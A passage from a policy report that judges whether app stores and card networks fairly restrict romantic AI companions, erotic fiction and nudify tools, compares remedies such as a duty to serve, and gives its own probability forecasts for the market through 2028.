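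Apple published its rule on 18+ ratings for romantic companions and explained that it wants ratings to reflect what an app does and to comply with local regulations, according to Rechsteiner (2026), in *App Store*. Some laws require stores to check ages for 18+ apps, but few say that a romantic chatbot belongs in that class, so the legal basis is only partial. Developers had only about two weeks between the first news reports, such as EconoTimes' *Apple Sets 18+ Minimum for Apps With Dating or Relationship Features* (2026), and the start of the rule.

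The rule treats developers equally, but it may be too uniform, since a 16-year-old could lose access to a language tutor because one of its characters flirts. Apple could reduce this problem by letting developers turn off romance for minors and keep a lower age rating for them. Adults can still use the product, although in some countries they must prove their age, and a developer who dislikes the rating can remove the feature. The rule is mostly legitimate, but it still needs a definition of "virtual companion".

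A processor that refuses payments for erotic fiction between adult characters can rely on its contract, but no public law supports the refusal if the sale is lawful. The rules vary in clarity. Stripe plainly excludes content made for sexual gratification, while Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 covers anything the company thinks may damage its goodwill. Payment companies do poorly on equal treatment, because readers buy explicit novels from large bookshops with the same cards. They do worse at giving reasons and hearing appeals. Civitai's processor stopped serving the site a day earlier than it had announced, and itch.io's writers had no contract with the banks whose limits governed their work.

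The refusal is also disproportionate. No real person appears in the story, and age checks are the right response to the main risk, that children will read it. Someone who believes such fiction encourages violence would weigh this differently, and that claim deserves more attention for stories about rape than for stories about willing partners. But the evidence is too weak to justify refusing either kind of story across a whole network. A single processor's refusal is easier to accept if the processor gives notice and the seller can find another.

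| Test | Banning nudify tools | 18+ rating for romantic companions | Refusing payment for erotic fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Clarity | Good, except at the edges | Partial | Good at Stripe, poor at Mastercard |
| Equal treatment | Poor in practice | Good | Poor |
| Reasons and appeal | Poor for small developers | Fair | Poor |
| Proportion | Strong | Fair | Weak |
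| Verdict | Legitimate rule, unfair enforcement | Mostly legitimate | Illegitimate across a network; tolerable from one processor |

The verdicts differ mainly because the cases differ in who gets hurt and what the customer loses. Nudify tools harm real people who never consented. Companion apps may harm some of their users, particularly children, and an age limit addresses that risk without restricting adults. Erotic fiction has no identifiable victim, and refusing service takes it away from adults who want it. The companies' procedures explain much less of the difference, since small sellers get poor explanations and weak appeals in two of the three cases.

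People disagree about proportion more than about the other tests, which is a drawback of relying on it. A campaigner and a novelist could both accept the first four tests and still reach opposite verdicts on a story. Testing companies this way could also make a network that published its rules and heard appeals seem entitled to govern sexual speech, when perhaps it should not be deciding the matter at all.

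### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Effect on nudify tools | Effect on romantic companions | Effect on erotic fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve lawful business | Could protect sellers where the tools are legal | Little, because Apple already allows them | Large |
| Published rules with appeal | Fewer mistakes; victims could challenge inaction | Clearer definitions | Moderate, because a clear rule can still be a bad one |
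| Direct regulation of AI firms | Large against sellers within reach of the law | Large | Depends on what legislators choose |
| Public payment systems | Little, if the operator excludes illegal sales | Small | Moderate, if customers use them |

**A duty to serve** would address the problem of concentration directly. In June 2026 Hanvey (2026), a member of the public, told the Federal Reserve that no bank or card company should be able to deny adult content while it holds such a monopoly on payments. A bill in Congress would move toward such a duty for large banks and card networks.

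Selling a nudify tool is generally legal in the United States, so a broad duty to serve lawful businesses could force networks to serve the sellers they have the best reason to refuse. To prevent this, legislators would have to ban the tools first or write an exception. The duty would also need a limit on fees, because a network could otherwise comply while charging more than any small seller could pay. It should probably bind the networks and leave small processors free to choose their clients. Networks could then no longer penalise acquirers for accepting lawful fiction, but a small processor that dislikes erotica could still refuse to handle it.

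**Published rules with an appeal** would cost less and meet less resistance. The European Union already requires online platforms, including app stores, to give reasons when they restrict content, and all but the smallest must handle complaints and take part in outside dispute settlement. It has no equivalent rules for card networks. Such rules would have to cover people who have no contract with the networks, such as writers on itch.io and women depicted in fake nudes.

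Someone would have to pay for the appeals. If a review cost, say, $500, a network earning $14 a month at ordinary rates from a chatbot with 1,000 subscribers would need about three years to cover it. At the adult surcharge rate of $124 a month, it would need about four months. The surcharge could fund reviews for the sellers who pay it, perhaps with a small filing fee that the network refunds if its decision was wrong.

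**Direct regulation of AI firms** leaves the decision to legislators, whom voters can remove, and courts, which publish their reasons. New York and California already regulate companion chatbots this way. A law can also require things that a card network is badly placed to check, such as how a chatbot responds to a suicidal user. But a law is hard to enforce against a foreign seller, and it can't make a company responsible for a model that someone runs at home.

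Legislators can also be stricter than card companies. China bans the sale of written pornography, which Visa and Mastercard permit. Governments still need intermediaries to enforce the law against sellers abroad. In Britain, a regulator asks a court for an order, so a public body makes the decision and the companies carry it out.

Public payment systems would give customers another way to pay. Brazil's central bank has run Pix, an instant payment service, since 2020, and the Federal Reserve opened FedNow, an instant service for banks, in 2023. Unlike Visa, an American public operator would have to respect the First Amendment. But customers use both services through banks or payment apps, which can still close a seller's account. Instant payments also usually lack card-style chargebacks, which suits sellers more than customers. Some buyers of erotica would rather have Visa hold a record of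 their purchases than a government.

The Free Speech Coalition, an adult industry group, is raising money for Opportunity Credit Union, which would serve people and businesses that banks have turned away. It would solve the problem of lost bank accounts that Lynx and DeVille describe, but sellers who wanted to accept cards through it would still have to follow Visa's and Mastercard's rules.

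## How will intermediaries shape companion and erotic AI through 2028?

Card networks have no legal duty to serve adult sellers or hear their appeals, and they are unlikely to acquire one soon. Without such a duty, the supply of companion and erotic AI will depend mostly on what intermediaries earn from it and what risks they fear. The forecasts below run to 31 December 2028 unless otherwise stated, and their percentages are this report's own estimates.

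### How large is the market?

Companion apps earned $150 million from in-app purchases in the first quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. *State of AI Apps 2026* (Ma, 2026) puts revenue from all generative AI apps at $1.9 billion for the same quarter, so companion apps earned about 8 percent of that. ChatGPT alone earned nearly $1.3 billion on phones. Digital Today reports that companion revenue rose about 30 percent from the previous quarter, which implies roughly $115 million in the last quarter of 2025.

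Other counts are much lower. Everything-PR's *AI Girlfriend Marketing* (2026) cites Appfigures, which counted 337 companion apps with revenue in August 2025 and expected them to earn just over $120 million that year. The two firms probably define a companion app differently, so the gap between their figures is not evidence of growth. Appfigures also found that the top 10 percent of apps took 89 percent of the revenue. That left about 300 smaller apps with $9 million of the $82 million earned in the first half of 2025, or about $5,000 a month each on average.

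These figures leave out websites, where explicit services operate. EverAI, which owns Candy.ai, tells its recruiters in *How to Pitch the Company to Candidates* that it has 50 million users and "nine-figure annualized revenue", or at least $100 million a year. The company has reason to sound large to applicants, though the same page requires recruiters to warn them that adult content is central to the business.

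| Company | Product | Yearly revenue at the latest rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanvue | Fan subscriptions, including to AI-made performers | $200 million, May 2026 | Outside estimate |
| EverAI | Explicit companions on the web | At least $100 million, undated | Recruiting material |
| Character.AI | Companions without explicit sex | About $64 million, 2026 | $5.3 million a month before bankruptcy |
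| CHAI | Chat with user-made characters | $58 million, end of 2025 | Press release |

The Fanvue estimate comes from *Fanvue*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, and the last figure comes from CHAI (2026). Fanvue also hosts human performers, so its revenue doesn't belong in a total for AI, but its growth illustrates displacement. *AI OnlyFans at $100M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that the rival site Fansly banned photorealistic AI content in June 2025, which left Fanvue as the only major adult subscription site that welcomed fully synthetic performers.

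No public source measures the share of companion revenue that passes through app stores, but a rough estimate is 60 to 75 percent. In-app purchases come to $600 million a year at the early 2026 rate, and web sales of $200 million to $400 million seem realistic because EverAI has many competitors on the web. If the only web sales were $100 million from EverAI, the stores' share would be 86 percent. For openly explicit services the share is close to zero, because both stores ban them.

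### What intermediaries earn and what they risk

Apple and Google together collect $90 million to $180 million a year from companion apps, at commissions of 15 to 30 percent. Apple sells more than $100 billion of services a year, so dropping these apps would barely affect its revenue. But it has little reason to drop them while an 18+ rating addresses the main complaint, which is about children.

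Card networks earn far less. Suppose explicit AI sites sell $300 million of $9.99 subscriptions a year, split evenly between Visa and Mastercard. At US rates, including the adult surcharges, the two networks would together collect about $2.5 million. Pornhub's $120 million settlement, which does not involve Visa, gives some idea of how large claims over child abuse material can be. Visa would need about 970 million adult payments of $9.99 to earn $120 million.

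Specialist processors have the opposite incentive. If they charge 10 percent, they and their acquirers earn $30 million on the same $300 million. They will work to keep explicit AI sellers by demanding filters and paperwork, for as long as the networks let them. This is the main reason to expect that explicit AI will be costly to sell rather than banned.

Checking a chatbot or image generator is getting cheaper because a monitoring company can use one AI model to send thousands of prompts to another. Cheaper tests will expose more disguised nudify apps, as well as rare failures in lawful products that a human inspector would have missed. There is a 60 percent chance that Visa or Mastercard will publish rules specifically on testing or filtering the output of AI generators.

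Competition between networks will probably help sellers little. Visa and Mastercard dropped Pornhub on the same day and left Backpage within days of each other. A network that kept serving such a site alone would gain a few sellers but take all of the bad publicity. Congress has considered a bill, described in JD Supra's *Credit Card Competition Act of 2026*, that would require large banks to offer a choice of unaffiliated networks for credit card payments. The Senate left it out of a housing bill in March, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Passes Housing Bill Without CCCA Amendment*. The Justice Department's antitrust case over Visa's debit cards has no trial date. Payments Dive puts the earliest realistic trial in 2028, so any remedy would probably come after the forecast period. Both the bill and the case concern fees, and a cheaper second network could still refuse adult sellers.

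### How earlier pressure ended

In ten well-documented episodes between 2015 and 2026, a payment company or app store helped force a platform to change how it handled sexual material.

| Outcome | Platforms | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| The intermediary stopped serving the sexual material | Backpage, Tumblr, Pornhub, Civitai, Tensor.Art | 5 |
| Service continued under new conditions | Steam, itch.io, Grok, pixivFANBOX | 4 |
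| The platform reversed the restriction | OnlyFans | 1 |

Some of these placements are debatable, since Tumblr later allowed nudity again and itch.io lost Stripe for its adult pages. Ten cases are also too few to estimate the chance of a reversal precisely at 10 percent from one example. A standard correction adds one imaginary case to each outcome, which gives 46 percent for a total refusal (6 of 13), 38 percent for new conditions and 15 percent for a reversal.

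Sexual material usually stayed available after an intermediary refused to serve a platform. None of the ten platforms on the list closed because of a refusal (the FBI shut down Backpage), and eight went on offering sexual material in some form. But the list leaves out small sellers who lost an account without press coverage, and they probably fared worse.

In all five total refusals, the platform let almost anyone post with little checking beforehand. Of the other five, only itch.io was equally open. Steam approves each game, and OnlyFans checks its performers' identities. A companion service that generates its own pictures resembles the platforms that kept their service, but one that lets users publish characters or galleries is closer to Civitai.

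Six of the ten episodes happened in 2025 and 2026. Steam and itch.io shared a cause, and Tensor.Art's trouble followed from Civitai's, so the six are better counted as four separate waves. If waves keep arriving at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in 2027 and 2028 is about 98 percent. Because the rate could fall, the forecast is a 95 percent chance that another well-known platform will restrict sexual content in those years and publicly blame a payment company or app store.

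### Romantic companions: in the stores, for adults

There is a 93 percent chance that Apple will still carry romantic AI companions with an 18+ rating at the end of 2028. Apple has just built a category for them, which companies rarely do for products they intend to remove. The remaining 7 percent is the chance that Apple removes them, either after a scandal involving a suicide or a child or because a law makes them too risky to carry.

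EconoTimes reported that developers must declare romantic features by 12 January 2027. By the end of March 2027, Grok will probably either carry an 18+ rating in Apple's American store or have dropped its romantic characters on the iPhone (85 percent). Google has no rule on romantic companions yet, but it will probably adopt one by the end of 2028 (70 percent), because it already restricts dating and random-chat apps to adults and the same legislators are pressing both stores.

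An adult rating will make some companies lose their teenage users but probably won't stop the category from growing. In-app revenue grew more than twelvefold in the three years to early 2026, or about 2.3 times a year. If growth slowed to 50 percent a year, companion apps would earn about $450 million in the last quarter of 2028. There is an 80 percent chance that Sensor Tower's figure for that quarter will exceed $300 million, since growth of 30 percent a year would be enough. The main risk to this forecast is the cost of serving users. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch* estimated that Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users but only $30 million in recurring revenue, or $1.50 a year per user.

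Investors have published far higher forecasts. The blog of Triple Minds, a software vendor, repeats one from ARK Investment Management that AI companions could earn $150 billion a year by 2030. Revenue of $800 million to $1 billion in 2026, including websites, would have to multiply by about 3.5 every year for four years to reach that figure. The market has never grown that fast over a comparable period, even from a much smaller base. The chance that ARK's forecast proves right is below 1 percent.

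### Explicit chat and images: on the web, at a price

Apple will almost certainly keep its ban on pornography in its own store (95 percent), so explicit services will stay on websites and, in Europe, in other app marketplaces. Their revenue depends more on whether they can take card payments there. Visa and Mastercard will very likely both still allow registered sellers to offer AI-made pornography of fictional adults (90 percent). Visa recently assigned such content to its adult category code, and Mastercard raised its charges for the whole adult industry in 2026. Both steps suggest that the networks are not preparing a ban.

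The networks' adult-content fees will probably rise again. Both networks have raised them since 2024, and there is a 75 percent chance that at least one will increase a fee or add a new one. Large sellers will absorb the extra cost. A small app earning $5,000 a month spends about 3 percent of its revenue on the two current registration fees, and losing the only bank willing to serve it would be much more serious.

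Individual sellers are at greater risk than the category as a whole. Candy.ai has an estimated 70 percent chance of still offering explicit companions and accepting Visa or Mastercard at the end of 2028. The estimate assumes that a service of its size has a one-in-five chance each year of serious trouble with a payment company, and that half of such cases end in a total refusal to process its payments. This gives about an 18 percent chance of refusal over two years. Another 12 percent covers the chance that Candy.ai is sold, fails or stops offering explicit content.

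Civitai's adult site is less likely to regain card payments (25 percent), because anyone can still upload models there. It has also loosened its rules since it lost card payments, which makes a new processor harder to find.

EverAI aims to reach 100 million users within 12 months and 500 million after that. There is a 60 percent chance that it will announce 100 million by the end of 2028, because a count of everyone who ever signed up only goes up. The chance of it reaching 500 million, about one in sixteen people on earth, is under 5 percent.

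### Will large AI companies sell erotica?

Tracey Follows, a futurist quoted by Axios, expects most of the big companies to stay out and smaller entrepreneurial firms to create "the equivalent of an OnlyFans but in the AI space". She is probably right about the big companies. OpenAI has a 20 percent chance of offering explicit chat to verified adults by the end of 2028. Google and Anthropic rule it out more firmly in their terms, and their chances are about 3 percent and 2 percent.

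OpenAI has only a weak financial incentive to revive the feature it shelved. Capturing all the revenue that companion apps now earn on phones would increase ChatGPT's mobile revenue by about 12 percent, and most of those apps' customers already have a companion they like. But OpenAI's chief executive has promised the feature once, better age checks would remove one of the reasons for shelving it, and a general slowdown in subscriptions would make it more attractive.

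xAI has already sold a flirtatious character inside a general assistant and kept its place in both app stores, so Follows's claim that the big companies "won't be able to go down this route" is too strong. Grok has a 75 percent chance of still offering adults some form of sexual role-play at the end of 2028.

An AI equivalent of OnlyFans would need annual revenue of $1.3 billion, the figure Asplund gives for OnlyFans in 2023. To reach that, Fanvue would have to grow more than sixfold from its May 2026 level, and EverAI perhaps more than tenfold. There is a 15 percent chance that either will report revenue at that annual rate by the end of 2028.

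### Nudify tools: harder to find, still available

Nudify tools will lose most of their open access to mainstream services as European and British bans add to the intermediaries' own rules. In the Tech Transparency Project's April 2026 audit, about 39 percent of the apps tested from Apple's search results and 41 percent from Google's could undress women or show them scantily clad. If the group repeats the audit with the same method in the second half of 2028, there is a 55 percent chance that both figures will be below 15 percent. There is a 90 percent chance that it will still find at least one working app in each store, because disguised apps are easy to replace.

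Websites will hold up better. Ten leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, and there is a 60 percent chance that the ten leading sites in October 2028 will get at least half as many. If visits fall by more than half, part of the drop would come from users moving to tools on their home computers and to private groups.

Legal pressure will probably reach the app stores before it reaches the banks. There is a 50 percent chance that an American state or city will sue Apple or Google over nudify apps, since San Francisco has already sent both companies a formal demand. Payment Expert suggests that payment companies may face rules specific to AI-generated harms, and that attention could then move to hosts and domain registrars. Congress is unlikely to pass such rules for payment companies by the end of 2028 (8 percent). Its 2025 law on intimate images didn't include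 any, and the networks can argue that they already ban such sales.

### Three events that would change the forecast

**If a court made a card network pay damages**, the networks would become stricter. They react even to early rulings. When a judge kept Visa in the Pornhub case in July 2022, its chief executive, Alfred Kelly, wrote in *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* (2022) that the company strongly disagreed. Visa still suspended card payments for advertising on Pornhub within a week, because the decision had "created new uncertainty", Kelly said (The Washington Times, 2022).

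The chance of such an award by the end of 2028 is about 8 percent. The case took five years to get past Visa's attempts to have it dismissed, so there is perhaps a 20 percent chance of a verdict on Visa by then, and the plaintiffs might have a 40 percent chance of winning if there is one. A settlement in which Visa pays is much more likely (35 percent) but would have a milder effect, because it would set no precedent.

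The grounds of a ruling would matter as much as the sum. By Buchalter's account, passive payment processing was not enough to sustain the claims in 2025, but Daily Journal's *Visa must face trafficking conspiracy claims over Pornhub payments* (2026) reports that they could proceed in 2026 on allegations of preferential treatment beyond a routine commercial relationship. A network that lost because of preferential treatment would have good reason to stop making exceptions. Sites with user uploads would suffer most, and text-only services least, because they show no real person.

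**Congress or a regulator imposes a binding duty to serve lawful businesses.** This would loosen the networks' rules for erotic fiction, but there is only a 4 percent chance that such a duty will cover both card networks and adult sellers by the end of 2028. The obvious vehicle is the Fair Access to Banking Act, but its sponsors have introduced versions since 2021 without success. Its penalties for networks are also small. PolicyRisk's *Fair Access to Banking Act* puts the fine at up to 10 percent of the value of the affected services, capped at $10,000 per violation. A network might rather pay that than defend a sale in the press. Large banks would face more serious consequences, such as losing access to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending.

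Regulators might intervene without Congress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has promised to act against discriminatory refusals, but Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* warns that this could exceed the agency's authority. Legislators may also protect favoured trades one at a time. In 2026 the House took up the *Protecting Privacy in Purchases Act* (GovInfo), which would stop card networks from requiring gun shops to have their own category code. Pornography sellers have had such a code for years, and no comparable bill would exempt them from it.

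**Customers widely adopt payment methods outside the card networks.** The likeliest is the stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer keeps at a fixed value, usually one dollar. PYMNTS's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Framework as January Compliance Date Approaches* (2026) reports that the OCC, a US bank regulator, has finished its rules for issuers ahead of a January 2027 deadline. Adult businesses were early users of online card payments and would probably adopt stablecoins early too. Sellers, including nudify sites, could then stay in business even if Visa or Mastercard refused to serve them.

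Payment habits change slowly, however, as Civitai's loss of buyers suggests. There is a 5 percent chance that stablecoins and instant bank transfers together will account for more than 10 percent of American online shopping by the end of 2028. Even if they did, sellers would depend on new intermediaries. American law requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to, and the companies that turn tokens into bank deposits can choose their customers.

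The estimates below show how far each event would move the main forecasts.

| Forecast for the end of 2028 | Current estimate | If a network pays damages | If networks must serve lawful sellers | If non-card payment is common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple carries romantic companions rated 18+ | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Visa and Mastercard both allow AI pornography of fictional adults | 90% | 78% | 98% | 90% |
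| Candy.ai sells explicit companions and takes Visa or Mastercard | 70% | 55% | 82% | 68% |
| OpenAI offers explicit chat | 20% | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| Leading nudify sites keep at least half their 2025 traffic | 60% | 55% | 63% | 70% |

If the three events were independent, the chance of at least one happening by the end of 2028 would be about 16 percent, but they are probably linked. A damages award would make acquirers drop more sellers, and those sellers would have a stronger reason to teach their customers to pay with stablecoins.
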